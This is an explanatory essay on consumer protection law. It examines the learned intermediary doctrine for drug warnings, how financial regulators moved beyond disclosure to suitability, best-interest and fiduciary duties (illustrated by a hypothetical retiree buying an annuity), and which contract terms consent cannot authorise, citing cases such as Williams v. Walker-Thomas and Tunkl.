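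That last point is convincing, but even patients who had seen the advertising needed an appointment and a minor operation to get Norplant, so a doctor could still have explained the risks or advised against it. A better argument for the exception is that advertisements mentioning only the benefits may give patients a false impression, which the doctor then has to correct. O'Hern also limited the burden on companies by presuming that a warning approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was adequate unless the patient could show otherwise.

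Washington's Supreme Court rejected New Jersey's advertising exception in 2022, in a case brought by a man who reportedly had a stroke after taking Cialis. The court said that the doctrine's policies "remain intact" when companies advertise, and that state law already regulates drug advertising sufficiently (Insurance Journal, 2022). A product liability lawyer told MedCity News that New Jersey was the only state to have recognised the exception.

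### The dispute over the doctrine itself

The Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia rejected the whole doctrine in *State of West Virginia ex rel. Johnson & Johnson Corporation v. Karl* (2007). Nancy Gellner had died a few days after starting to take Propulsid, a stomach drug, and her estate sued her doctor and the drug's maker. The judges ruled three to two that the company could not rely on having warned the doctor. A dissenting opinion complains that the court had dismissed the doctrine's rationales as "largely outdated and unpersuasive".

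Justice Maynard, who agreed with the majority, worried about who would pay. He imagined a small-town doctor who prescribes a heavily advertised drug that injures the patient. Under the doctrine, the doctor would remain in the lawsuit while the company that advertised the drug would not. This complaint is fair if the advertising created the demand, but weaker if the company gave the doctor a clear warning and she ignored it.

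The Federalist Society's *West Virginia Supreme Court Strikes Down Learned Intermediary Rule* criticises the judges for relying on the growth of consumer advertising when no advertising was at issue in the case. Changes in the market may justify an exception, but they don't justify removing the protection from a company that never advertised. West Virginia's legislature restored the doctrine by statute in 2016.

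Texas had already gone the other way in *Centocor v. Hamilton* (2012), when its Supreme Court adopted the learned intermediary doctrine for prescription drugs and overturned a $3.8 million verdict, according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas Supreme Court Recognizes "Learned Intermediary" Prescription Drug Defense* (2012). Ten years later, Washington's judges said that every state had adopted the doctrine "in some iteration", as quoted by Drug & Device Law. Courts now disagree mostly about its limits.

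### When the doctor would have recommended it anyway

*Himes* concerned what a patient must prove when a manufacturer has failed to warn the doctor. Michelle Himes had severe depression that at least nine drugs had not relieved. Her doctor, Raymond Fidaleo, gave her electroconvulsive therapy 26 times, using a machine made by Somatics. She said she had heard only about short-term memory loss, and the treatment caused her permanent amnesia and brain damage, by her account. Somatics assumed for the sake of argument that this was true and that it had not warned Fidaleo adequately. It argued that she should still lose, because Fidaleo testified that he would have recommended the treatment even if he had known.

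The California judges disagreed. They reasoned that nobody would need informed consent if only the doctor's decision mattered. Himes could succeed by showing that a better warning would have led Fidaleo to tell her about the risk, and that a prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment despite his advice. This test is similar to the one in *Canterbury* but harder to pass, because the jury must imagine a patient whose doctor tells her about possible brain damage and also explains why the treatment is worth it. Somatics argued that no prudent person with Himes's history would have refused it.

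Causation can be hard to prove even after a court has decided what the manufacturer had to do. The man who took Cialis lost in a federal appeals court in March 2026 because he could not prove causation, according to Hollingsworth LLP's *Non-Prescribing Treating Physicians and Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (2026).

In *Himes*, Somatics' lawyer claimed that Fidaleo had never read any of the material the company sent him, so a stronger warning would have made no difference. The judges left open, in a footnote, whether that would defeat a patient's claim. If it would, a manufacturer that wrote a poor warning could escape liability because the doctor was careless too.

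### Do doctors read the warnings and pass them on?

O'Hern cites a 1997 FDA survey of 1,000 patients, in which only a third said their doctors had told them about the dangerous side effects of drugs they were taking. Some of the others had probably forgotten. But *Physician Communication When Prescribing New Medications* (Tarn et al., 2006) used recordings of consultations and found a similar result: doctors mentioned side effects for 35 per cent of the new drugs they prescribed.

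Researchers can check whether doctors follow a warning more easily than whether they have read it. Propulsid (cisapride), the drug in *Karl*, could cause fatal heart rhythms in people who had certain illnesses or took certain other medicines. In June 1998 the FDA strengthened the warning on the label, and the manufacturer wrote to doctors across the country. *Contraindicated Use of Cisapride* (Smalley et al., 2000) used records from three American health programmes to compare the year before with the year after. The share of Propulsid users who should not have been taking it fell from 26 to 24 per cent in one programme, from 30 to 28 per cent in another and from 60 to 58 per cent in the third.

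The records can't show whether doctors missed the warning, forgot it or decided to take the risk. Some may not have known what another doctor had prescribed. But a prominent warning to experts barely changed what they did. This evidence covers only one drug, and doctors may respond better to a warning that appears on the screen while they write the prescription.

Drug companies also pay many of the doctors they warn. Mitchell and colleagues (2021) reviewed 36 studies in *Are Financial Payments From the Pharmaceutical Industry Associated With Physician Prescribing?* In 30 of them, every analysis linked payments to more prescribing of the company's drugs, higher costs or similar outcomes, and the other six had mixed results. Companies may spend more on doctors who already like their products, so these studies don't prove that money changes prescriptions. But the experiments on conflicts of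 interest give some reason to think it could.

### What makes an intermediary useful

Warning an expert protects the end user only if the expert understands the product, knows the person, is independent of the seller and exercises judgement. A medical licence is reasonable evidence that a doctor can understand a warning, and her notes show whether she knew the patient's history. Her independence and judgement are harder to check, because a prescription doesn't show whether the manufacturer bought her meals, or whether she thought about it for ten minutes or copied last year's. Courts applying the learned intermediary doctrine mostly ask what the manufacturer told the doctor, so they may never examine either one.

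An expert can also meet one condition but not another. A salaried doctor with no ties to the manufacturer may have only a few minutes for each patient, while a specialist who knows the drug thoroughly may have learned about it as the manufacturer's paid consultant. Replacing one with the other would only substitute one problem for another.

When the intermediary's reliability is in doubt, the simplest precaution is to warn both the intermediary and the end user, as the Massachusetts court required for the pill. A leaflet by itself is weak protection, since many patients won't read it or will misunderstand it. It could also frighten a patient away from a drug she needs, although she can discuss it with her doctor before deciding. But it gives her a chance to ask about a risk the doctor has forgotten to mention. Anita Reyes's mother had no such chance, because the only warning was in a package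 she never saw.

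## What did financial regulators add when disclosure was not enough?

Financial regulators have given firms a job much like the prescribing doctor's, but specify in more detail what a firm must learn about its customers and what it must then do.

ASIC and AFM's *Disclosure* (2019), a joint report by the Australian and Dutch financial regulators, explains why the regulators no longer wanted to rely mainly on disclosure. They had found over many years that it often failed to help ordinary people choose. They still think disclosure is necessary. Journalists and competitors use it to compare firms, and customers can refer to it in a dispute.

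Disclosure fell short partly because financial products are complicated, however clearly a document describes them. In an experiment with 406 Australians, 41 per cent of those who read a two-page summary picked the best home insurance policy, the same share as among those who read the full document. The AFM asked 384 Dutch investors to divide €10,000 among three bonds, one of which matched or beat the others on cost, risk and return. Given a three-page summary, 34 per cent put all their money in that bond, compared with 24 per cent of those given a slightly longer one. Some of the remaining investors may have spread their money out of habit, which is usually sensible. But even with the three-page summary, 13 per cent put nothing in the best bond.

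Hiring an adviser solves this problem only if clients can recognise good advice. In 2011 ASIC studied 64 people aged 50 to 69 who had sought advice about retirement. Eighty-six per cent thought the advice was good, but ASIC's assessors rated only 3 per cent of it good, 58 per cent adequate and 39 per cent poor. The sample was small, and "adequate" advice may still leave someone better off. But 81 per cent of the clients trusted their advice "a lot", so at least a fifth of all the clients trusted poor advice that much.

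Firms can also obey a disclosure rule in ways that defeat its purpose. Some Australian payday lenders put a compulsory warning at the bottom of the web page, or showed it only after customers had entered their contact details. Even a well-known warning may have little effect. Within half a year, more than 80 per cent of Dutch people could recite the warning "Caution! Borrowing money costs money", but the AFM later found that it had no short-term effect on what borrowers did.

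Most of the Australian payday borrowers who spoke to ASIC's researchers already knew the loans were expensive, so they would have learned little from a more informative envelope like the one that helped some American payday borrowers. They borrowed because they urgently needed money and had few other choices.

Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, said disclosure should no longer be the default consumer protection. ASIC and its Dutch counterpart, the AFM, suggested that rules about how firms design products and whom they sell them to might sometimes work better.

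### One retiree under six sets of rules

Suppose Ruth, who is 67, has $300,000 in retirement savings. A friend has told her about a variable annuity, an insurance contract whose value depends on investment funds and that can guarantee an income for life. The one she wants costs 3 per cent a year, or about $9,000 in the first year, and has a heavy charge for taking money out within seven years. A simple fund might cost her $600 a year, with no guarantees.

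The table shows how six kinds of rule would treat Ruth's request. The first leaves most of the judgement to her, and the last two let firms and regulators settle much of it before she asks.

| Rule | What the firm must find out | What the firm must do | Can Ruth buy the annuity anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness test (EU) | Her knowledge and experience | Warn her if the product seems too complex for her, or if she won't answer | Yes |
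| Suitability duty (EU) | Her knowledge, finances, aims and ability to bear losses | Recommend only products that fit | Yes, if she orders it without advice |
| Regulation Best Interest (US) | Her circumstances, the product's risks and costs, and the reasonable alternatives | Recommend only what is in her best interest, without putting its own interest first | Yes, if she orders it without a recommendation |
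| Fiduciary duty (US investment advisers) | Her circumstances and aims, as they change | Act loyally and carefully throughout the relationship | Usually, by instructing the adviser or going elsewhere |
| Target-market rules (Australia) | What kind of customer the product suits | Take reasonable steps to sell it to that kind of customer | Sometimes, but the seller may turn her away |
| Consumer Duty (UK) | Whether the product offers fair value and how customers fare | Avoid foreseeable harm and fix or withdraw poor products | Only if a firm still sells it |

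### Checking the client

The European Union's main investment law, MiFID II, has applied since 2018 and requires sellers to assess customers. A companion law sets similar tests for investments sold as insurance, such as Ruth's annuity. If she orders it online without advice, the seller must give her an appropriateness test, which checks whether she has the knowledge and experience to understand the product's risks. The seller might ask whether she has owned an annuity before and what she did for a living. If her answers suggest she won't understand the product, the seller must warn her, but she can still buy it.

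The test is therefore quite close to disclosure, except that the warning depends on who is buying. It also doesn't check whether Ruth can afford the product. An experienced investor about to risk her only savings may get no warning, even though a wealthy beginner might. Under MiFID II, clients who order simple products such as ordinary shares on their own initiative can usually skip the test.

If Ruth asks for advice, the adviser has a duty to recommend only products that fit her circumstances and aims, known as a suitability duty. If she needs $40,000 next year to repair her roof, an annuity with a seven-year withdrawal charge is probably unsuitable for all her savings, however well she understands it. The adviser must make no recommendation if he can't get the information he needs, and must explain in writing how any recommendation he makes suits her.

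A suitable product does not have to be the best one, but the adviser has to consider whether a cheaper or simpler equivalent would do. Ruth can also reject the advice and place the order herself, in which case the seller has to apply only the weaker test.

### Putting the client first

American brokers once had to meet a suitability standard for ordinary customers too. Since June 2020 they have had to follow Regulation Best Interest, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule. A broker who recommends Ruth's annuity must have a reasonable basis for thinking it is in her best interest, after considering reasonable alternatives and their costs. His firm must also limit incentives that could bias his recommendations, for example by ending sales contests for particular products.

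The rule doesn't define "best interest", and it lets the broker earn a commission. It applies mainly when the broker makes a recommendation. Unless he has agreed to monitor Ruth's account, he needn't tell her two years later that a better product has appeared. He hasn't recommended the annuity if she asks for it by name and he just processes the order, but he probably has if he calls it a good choice for someone her age.

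Fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act loyally and carefully in another person's interests, goes further. American investment advisers owe it to their clients throughout the relationship. But under the SEC's reading, an adviser can keep a conflict of interest if he discloses it fully and the client gives informed consent. This brings back the problem that clients are bad at judging how much a conflict has distorted the advice.

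ERISA, the law on workplace pensions, is stricter. It prohibits many conflicted payments unless the adviser meets the conditions of an exemption. For an adviser who earns commission, it therefore matters a great deal whether he counts as a fiduciary under it.

A 2024 US Department of Labor rule would have made many more brokers and insurance agents fiduciaries when they advised people about retirement savings. Courts suspended it before it took effect, and two federal courts in Texas struck it down in March 2026. On 18 March, the Department removed it from the federal regulations and restored a test from 1975. The International Foundation of Employee Benefit Plans' *DOL Vacates 2024 Definition of an Investment Advice Fiduciary* (2026) reports that the change took effect on 20 April and that the Department had no current plans to propose a replacement. In July, Simpson Thacher's *DOL Vacates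 the 2024 Retirement Security Rule* (2026) still described the rule as vacated.

The 1975 test has five parts, and Groom Law Group's *DOL Rolls Back 2024 Fiduciary Rule and 2020 Interpretation of Five-Part Test* stresses that an adviser must meet all of them to count as a fiduciary:

1. He advises on the value of investments or on whether to buy or sell them.
2. He does so regularly.
3. He and the client have an agreement or understanding about the advice.
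4. They expect it to be a primary basis for the client's decisions.
5. He tailors it to the client's particular needs.

Ruth may move her retirement savings only once, on the advice of someone she never sees again. This could be the largest financial decision of her life, but the advice would probably fail the second part of the test because it isn't given regularly. She would still have some protection from Regulation Best Interest and the states' own best-interest standards, which remain in force, according to InvestmentNews' *Texas court tosses Biden-era DOL fiduciary rule, handing win to industry groups* (2026).

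### Changing the product and the payment

Duties on advisers don't protect customers who buy without one. Since October 2021, Australian law has required companies to decide, before they sell most financial products to the public, what kind of customer each product is likely to suit. Ruth's insurer might say that the annuity is for retirees who want a guaranteed income, can leave the money alone for seven years and have other savings. The insurer must then take reasonable steps to sell the annuity to such people. Selling it through a website to anyone with a credit card would probably breach that duty.

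The seller doesn't have to assess Ruth individually, so a few questions may be enough. An adviser who studies her circumstances can recommend the product even if she falls outside the target market, because he owes her a separate duty to act in her best interests. The main weakness is that the insurer writes the target market description. It could describe the annuity's market only as "people seeking retirement income", which excludes hardly anyone.

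People may also think these rules guarantee more than they do. The AFM approves prospectuses for being complete, consistent and clear, but does not check whether the information in them is correct. ASIC and AFM report that in 2016, 43 per cent of Dutch retail investors thought the AFM checked this. Ruth could similarly conclude that an annuity with an official target market must be right for her.

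Since July 2023, the UK's Consumer Duty has applied to products on sale, covering their price as well as their design. Firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and check that what customers pay is reasonable for what they get. Ruth's insurer would have to justify the $9,000 by the value of the guarantee. It would also have to test whether customers understand important documents and monitor how customers fare after they buy. Customers can still lose money on a fair investment, and the regulator does not treat every loss as a breach.

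The UK also changed how advisers are paid. Since the end of 2012, companies have not been allowed to pay advisers commission for recommending new retail investments. Ruth would instead pay her adviser a fee they had agreed beforehand. The ban removes his reason to favour the annuity, so she doesn't have to discount his advice because of it. A conflict remains if his fee is a percentage of the money he manages, because he still earns more when she invests than when she pays off her mortgage.

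In May 2023, the European Commission proposed a narrower ban, on commissions for sales made without advice, as part of its Retail Investment Strategy. A parliamentary committee voted to drop the ban in March 2024, according to the European Parliament's *EU strategy for retail investors*. The final text lets each country decide whether to ban commissions and requires firms to check that their products offer value for money by comparing them with similar ones, according to Linklaters' *EU Retail Investment Strategy*.

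National ambassadors approved that text on 5 June 2026, but Parliament still had to confirm it (Roux, 2026, *EU retail investment deal approved by national ambassadors*). Luxembourg's banking association, ABBL, expected the changes to apply towards the end of 2028 at the earliest (*Retail Investment Strategy*).

### Do these duties improve what people buy?

The best evidence comes from annuities like Ruth's. Egan, Ge and Tang (2022) found in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* that sales of variable annuities in the United States were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'. Insurers usually paid brokers more for selling expensive annuities.

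In April 2015 the Department of Labor proposed an earlier rule that would have made brokers fiduciaries when they advised on retirement savings. Sales of high-expense variable annuities fell by 52 per cent between the first quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2016. The department did not issue the final rule until April 2016, so sales fell before anyone could enforce the duty, presumably because brokers and insurers were preparing for it. A court struck the rule down in 2018.

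Other events that year could also have reduced sales. But sales of all variable annuities fell by only 19 per cent, from $32 billion to $26 billion, according to InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities*, so a general loss of interest in annuities would not explain why sales of the expensive ones fell so much more.

Courts in some American states impose a fiduciary duty on brokers, while courts in others don't. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) compared sales of deferred annuities, which start paying out some time after purchase, near the borders between such states. Where brokers owed the duty, their clients' annuities returned about 0.25 percentage points more a year, after adjusting for risk. If Ruth's $300,000 grew at 3.25 per cent instead of 3 per cent, she would have about $9,900 more after ten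 years.

The duty could raise returns in two ways. It might make bad advice more costly to give, for example because clients can sue. Or it might raise the fixed cost of doing business, so that some firms leave and the remaining ones give better advice. Bhattacharya and colleagues found evidence of both. In their simulations, advice kept improving as the duty became stricter, but this result depends on their model of the market, since no state had imposed the strictest versions.

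An audit of advisers suggests why a duty of loyalty might help. For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent trained people posing as clients on nearly 300 visits to advisers in the Boston area. Some brought portfolios built by buying whatever had risen recently, and others brought cheap, well-diversified index funds. Advisers tended to go along with chasing returns, which generates business for them, and steered clients towards expensive, actively managed funds even when the client already had a good portfolio.

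Many advisers may believe in what they sell. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero tested this in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (2021), using the records of thousands of Canadian advisers and their clients. The advisers invested their own money much as their clients did, trading often, chasing returns and buying expensive funds. After fees, both groups trailed the market by roughly 3 per cent a year. The advisers kept investing this way after they left the industry, so they weren't just setting an example for customers.

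If Ruth's adviser owns the same annuity and sincerely recommends it, a duty of loyalty or a ban on commission may not change the advice. Ruth would need a better-trained adviser, or a rule that makes the insurer justify the price. This doesn't contradict the annuity studies, since incentives may still determine which products advisers learn about and come to believe in. But it means regulators can't fix bad advice just by removing conflicts of interest.

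### When the firm knows too little about the client

An adviser can satisfy a suitability duty on paper with a short tick-box questionnaire. Ruth may have to say how she would feel if her savings fell by 20 per cent. She may have no idea, because it has never happened to her. If she ticks "comfortable", the adviser has a record that supports a risky recommendation, and she may have trouble complaining later.

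Firms can also influence the answers. The AFM studied credit checks for mobile phones in which the form already contained a suggested income. According to ASIC and AFM, the share of applicants who reported an income within 5 per cent of the suggested figure rose by 20.5 percentage points. The check was meant to prevent overborrowing, but a firm could weaken it through its choice of suggested income.

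Asking more questions won't necessarily help, because people get tired and answer carelessly. Under the EU's new strategy, advisers must base suitability assessments on "proportionate and necessary" information, according to FinTech Global's *EU deal tightens retail investment rules to protect consumers*. This requirement could spare Ruth pointless questions or give advisers an excuse to learn less about her. It would be more useful to ask her how much she thinks she would get back if she needed all her money in the second year. As with teach-back, her answer would show whether she had missed the withdrawal charge.

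### When fewer people get advice

Stricter duties raise firms' costs, so firms may stop serving customers who bring in little revenue. A commission ban also makes the price of advice visible. Ruth might pay $3,000 for advice on $300,000, but someone with $10,000 to invest won't, and few advisers would want the work. Fewer than one in ten British adults get regulated financial advice in a given year, but many people went without it before the ban too, so this figure doesn't show that the ban caused the shortage.

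EFAMA, the European fund managers' trade association, makes a related complaint in *EU Member States endorse Retail Investment Strategy* (2026), calling the final text of the EU's strategy a missed opportunity that fails to remove barriers to investing. EFAMA's members would earn more if more people invested, but the complaint could still be right.

The $6 billion fall in annuity sales is often cited as evidence for the same worry. Some of those buyers may have gone without advice or a guaranteed income they needed, while others may have bought cheaper funds instead. Sales totals don't show how many did each. Losing access to advice also harms people only if the advice was better than what they would have done alone, which may not have been true for the two-fifths of the retirees ASIC studied who received poor advice.

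Regulators can reduce the problem by allowing something between full advice and none. The UK has created "targeted support", which lets firms suggest products to groups of customers with similar needs without fully assessing each person. A firm might tell retirees with large cash savings that people in their position often consider investing some of the money. This support is cheaper than full advice but more likely to miss a fact like Ruth's leaking roof.

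### When the firm's view replaces the client's

Ruth may know exactly what the annuity costs and still want it. Perhaps she watched her parents run out of money and would pay $9,000 a year to stop worrying. An adviser who calls this irrational and refuses to recommend the annuity could be repeating the mistake Dina McLellan made when she decided that caesareans were not in her patients' interests.

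The adviser should therefore find out whether Ruth is mistaken about the product or wants something he wouldn't choose. If she thinks the charge is 0.3 per cent, he should correct her. If she knows it is 3 per cent and can explain what she is getting for it, his disagreement is a much weaker reason to stop her. He may still have to point out that a cheaper annuity offers the same guarantee.

Rules on advice leave more room for this kind of disagreement than rules on products, because Ruth can place an order without a recommendation but can't buy an annuity that no company sells. Regulators should therefore be more certain before they remove a product than before they restrict a recommendation. They can be fairly sure when one annuity costs three times as much as another with the same guarantee, but they have much less basis for deciding that a lifetime income isn't worth $9,000 a year to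 Ruth.

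## What should consent be unable to authorise?

A regulator who takes an annuity off the market stops everyone from buying it. The law can also allow a sale but make part of the contract unenforceable, whatever the customer signed. A non-waivable term is a legal protection that stays in force even if the protected person agrees to give it up. Under the doctrine of unconscionability, judges can also refuse, case by case, to enforce a contract or term that is grossly unfair and that someone agreed to without real choice.

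### The furniture shop's clause

The best-known American case on unconscionability is the D.C. Circuit's *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (1965). Ora Lee Williams had been buying household goods in monthly instalments from a Washington shop since 1957. In April 1962, when she still owed $164, she bought a stereo for $514.95. The shop knew that she supported herself and seven children on $218 a month from the government, because that figure and her social worker's name were written on the back of the contract. She soon fell behind, and the shop tried to take back everything it had sold her since December 1957.

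The shop relied on an obscure clause that divided each payment among all her purchases, in proportion to what she still owed on each. If she had paid $100 just after buying the stereo, about $76 would have gone towards the stereo and $24 towards the older goods, reducing her older debts only from $164 to about $140. No item could be paid off until all of them were, so the shop kept the right to repossess every item until then.

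Over the years Williams had bought goods worth about $1,800 and paid about $1,400. If her payments had gone to the oldest debts first, she would have owned everything except the stereo. The shop made the same claim in *Thorne v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Company*, where the buyers had paid $1,422 towards goods worth $1,855. The lower court, the D.C. Court of Appeals, found for the shop in both cases. Its judges condemned the shop's treatment of Williams but thought that only Congress could change the law.

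Judge Skelly Wright, on the D.C. Circuit, disagreed. He accepted that people who sign a contract without knowing its terms usually take the risk of a bad bargain. But when someone with little bargaining power signs a commercially unreasonable contract and knows little or nothing about its terms, he thought she probably never consented to all of them. He thought courts should then ask whether the terms are too unfair to enforce.

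Lawyers now divide unconscionability into two kinds. Procedural unconscionability is a fault in how the parties made the contract, such as hidden terms or the lack of a meaningful choice. Substantive unconscionability is a fault in the contract's content, namely a term that unreasonably favours one side. In *Bounded Rationality, Standard Form Contracts, and Unconscionability* (2003), Korobkin explains that most American courts require both, and usually look at the content only after finding a fault in the process.

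Wright tested fairness by asking whether the terms were extreme by the business practices of the time and place, so an unfair clause might pass because every shop in a poor neighbourhood used it. The D.C. Circuit never decided whether this clause was unconscionable, because Wright sent the case back to the trial court for more facts.

### The European test

The European Union's *Council Directive 93/13/EEC on unfair terms in consumer contracts* (1993) depends less on what the consumer knew. It covers terms that the seller drafted in advance and the consumer could not influence. Such a term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties' rights and obligations, to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract still applies if it can work without that term.

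Judges still consider the circumstances in which the consumer signed. But she doesn't have to prove that she misunderstood the term, and the seller can't make it binding just by proving that she read it. An annex lists suspect terms, such as those that limit a seller's liability for injuring a customer, impose disproportionate penalties, or let the seller change the contract without a valid reason. These terms are not automatically unfair unless a member country makes them so.

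The directive does not let judges review the price or the main subject of the contract if the seller stated them in plain language. A European judge could probably have struck out the shop's repayment clause, but could not have ruled on whether the stereo was worth $514.95.

### Rights that a signature cannot remove

Hugo Tunkl entered the UCLA Medical Center, a charitable research hospital, in June 1956. He was in great pain, sedated and probably unable to read when he signed an admission form that released the hospital from liability for its employees' negligence, as long as it had chosen them carefully. He later sued over his treatment by two doctors, and his widow continued the case after he died.

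A jury found that Tunkl either knew or should have known what the release meant. In the California Supreme Court's *Tunkl v. Regents of University of California* (1963), the judges held that it was void anyway. They listed features that make such a release invalid:

- The business is of a kind that governments usually regulate.
- It offers an important service, often a necessity, to any member of the public who qualifies.
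- It has far more bargaining power than its customers.
- It uses a standard form, and customers cannot pay a reasonable extra fee for protection against negligence.
- Customers put themselves or their property under its control.

A contract needs only some of these features, and the hospital's had all of them. The hospital argued that claims would divert money from research, where doctors may not yet have settled standards of care. The judges replied that patients would still have to prove negligence, and that the standard of care would allow for the treatment being experimental. So a patient can still accept the risks of careful surgery but can't agree to let the hospital be careless.

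In addition to the limits set by *Tunkl*, California's code bars releases that excuse violations of the law. The law firm Horvitz & Levy describes a cyclist who signed a release before a ride, hit a pothole on a public road and suffered a brain injury. Two lower courts relied on *Tunkl* to uphold the release, but the California Supreme Court reversed them because the cyclist had sued under a statute on dangerous public property.

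Legislators and regulators have written similar protections into other areas:

- **Research consent.** American federal rules prohibit consent forms that make participants waive, or appear to waive, their legal rights, or that release researchers from liability for negligence.
- **Warranties.** An American company that gives a written warranty on a consumer product generally cannot disclaim the basic warranties that state law implies. In many states, a landlord must keep a home fit to live in even if the tenant has agreed otherwise.
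- **Cooling-off periods.** American buyers can cancel many door-to-door sales within three business days. People in the European Union usually have 14 days to cancel an online purchase. Sellers cannot ask customers to sign these rights away.

Cooling-off periods give people time to reconsider after the salesman has gone, without changing the terms. In the experiments with dice, many people changed their minds once the adviser had left the room, which suggests that this could help. But a cooling-off period is useful only if the buyer can discover the problem before it ends. Even with a month to return the stereo, Williams might not have noticed the repayment clause, which mattered only once she missed a payment.

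### Why competition may not remove bad terms

Suppose a full warranty on a washing machine costs the manufacturer $10 and is worth $15 to each buyer. If buyers compare warranties, manufacturers will offer the full one, because buyers will pay $10 more for it. But if buyers compare only prices, the machine with a poor warranty looks like the better deal. Manufacturers that offer the full warranty lose sales, and every buyer misses out on $5 of value.

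Korobkin's main argument is that buyers can weigh only a few features of a purchase, which he calls salient. Competition improves salient features but pushes sellers to make the others worse so they can cut prices. He concludes that judges should generally enforce the terms buyers consider, and that the state should police the rest.

Making buyers initial every clause wouldn't solve the problem, because they might see a clause and still ignore it when deciding what to buy. They also can't rely on the few people who read contracts to get better terms for everyone. A company that improves a term to please those readers has to charge more, and it then loses customers who look only at the price.

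Sellers may also have little reason to advertise a good contract term. A company that advertised how easily customers could sue it might mostly attract people inclined to sue.

*Behavioral Law and Economics* disputes this kind of reasoning, arguing that studies of credit cards and standard contracts don't show that theories about consumers' biases predict behaviour better than ordinary price theory. The dispute matters for regulation because a law against one charge achieves little if companies raise another.

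### Fee limits and disclosure in the same law

In 2009 the US Congress passed the Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure Act, or CARD Act. It restricted late fees and barred banks from charging a customer for exceeding her credit limit unless she had explicitly agreed to such fees. It also required monthly statements to show how long the debt would take to repay, and what it would cost, if she made only the minimum payments. Next to this, statements had to show the monthly payment that would clear the debt in 36 months.

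In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (2015), Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues studied 160 million credit card accounts at the eight largest American banks from 2008 to 2012. They compared consumer cards with small business cards, which the 2009 CARD Act did not cover. Costs on the two kinds of card had moved together before the Act, so a gap that opened afterwards was probably due to it.

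| | Fee limits | Repayment disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on borrowers | Fees fell by 1.6% of balances a year | The share of accounts paying the 36-month amount rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3% |
| Estimated national saving | $11.9 billion a year | At most $57 million a year |

The fee limits saved borrowers about 200 times as much as the disclosure did. Borrowers with low credit scores saved about $58 per account each year, compared with about $8 for other borrowers.

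Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that banks had raised interest charges to make up for the lost fees. Their data can't rule out a partial offset, but an offset above 61 per cent is unlikely. Even if banks had recovered 61 per cent of all the lost fees, borrowers would still have saved about $4.6 billion a year, about 80 times as much as the disclosure saved them. Credit limits did not fall noticeably either, although the estimate for new accounts was too imprecise to be reassuring. They had only about two years of data after the Act, so they could have missed slower changes.

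This evidence is unusually good, but it doesn't cleanly compare consent with prohibition. Fees for exceeding the credit limit accounted for more than half of the fall among borrowers with low scores, and banks could still charge those fees to anyone who agreed to them. Much of the saving may therefore have come from protecting people who never agreed to them. The disclosure was also easy to miss, because many people who banked online had to open the full statement to see it.

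### Void clauses that tenants still obey

A ban may not help people who don't know about it. Suppose a lease makes the tenant pay to repair the heating, although the law makes the landlord responsible. No judge would enforce the clause, but when the heating fails, the tenant reads the lease and pays without challenging it.

According to a review in Jotwell, Furth-Matzkin examined 70 leases from the Boston area and found at least one unenforceable clause in 51 of them (73 per cent). Her article *On the Unexpected Use of Unenforceable Contract Terms* adds that landlords regularly left out of their leases most of the rights that tenants cannot lose. An earlier version, *On the Surprising Use of Unenforceable Contract Terms*, also draws on a survey of 279 tenants and suggests that tenants in a dispute are likely to treat whatever the lease says as binding. Her later paper *The Harmful Effects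 of Unenforceable Contract Terms* (2019) uses experiments to study how such clauses affect tenants.

The Boston sample was small, and many of the leases came from students. But *Leases as Forms* (Hoffman and Strezhnev, 2021) examined about 170,000 leases from eviction cases in Philadelphia and also found that unenforceable terms were very common. These terms were more likely to appear in leases for expensive homes in richer, whiter areas. Landlords there used shared forms, available online for a small fee, so some may not have known the terms were unlawful.

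A landlord has little reason to remove the clause if the worst that can happen is that a judge ignores it. The American rule on research consent is better designed because it also prohibits language that only *appears* to waive participants' rights. The European directive lets consumer groups challenge standard terms before any customer is in a dispute. A 2019 amendment also requires member countries to provide for fines in some cross-border cases, and the maximum fine must be at least 4 per cent of the seller's turnover in the countries concerned.

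### Higher prices and fewer choices

A ban on a bad term can still make some customers worse off. If the full warranty on the washing machine were worth only $5 to buyers, a law requiring it would make them pay $10 for it. Without the clause in Williams's contract, the shop might have charged her more or refused her credit, and she may have preferred a risky loan to no stereo.

The CARD Act also limited lenders' power to raise a borrower's interest rate when they learned something new about her, with similarly mixed effects. Nelson (2025), in *Private Information and Price Regulation in the US Credit Card Market*, estimates that prices fell for high-risk borrowers but rose for some others, and that more than 30 per cent of the safest subprime borrowers faced prices above what they were willing to pay. Average prices fell and consumers gained overall, but some careful borrowers in effect paid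 for others' protection.

The objection that banning a contract term takes away choice is weaker when the customer never considered the term. Korobkin points out that people can't realistically negotiate every term of a modern contract, so either the seller or the law will impose most of them. The objection is stronger when someone understands a risk and wants to accept it for a lower price. The judges in *Tunkl* left some room for that choice, since they counted it against the hospital that patients could not pay more to keep their right to sue.

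### Terms that legislators can name

Unconscionability also creates uncertainty, because the parties may not learn whether a term is valid until years after they signed. Williams went through three courts without a final answer. Korobkin adds that judges seldom know what a term costs sellers or how much buyers in general value it. He would therefore require strong proof from a buyer before a court struck out a term.

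A law that names the forbidden term avoids most of this uncertainty. Hospitals in California know they can't ask patients to excuse negligence, and an inspector can find such a clause without knowing anything about the patient who signed it. Such a law works when a term harms nearly everyone and the same replacement suits most contracts.

Setting contract terms by legislation works less well when the best term depends on the product. A proposed New Jersey law would have stopped sellers from shifting to customers any risk greater than the value of the purchase, so someone who rented a lawn tiller for $100 could never owe more than $100 for damaging it. Korobkin thinks this might be sensible for tillers but not for cars, because drivers can do a lot to avoid damage by choosing where to drive and park. He would let legislators write the terms that buyers overlook if one version suits most contracts,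 and leave the more variable ones to judges.

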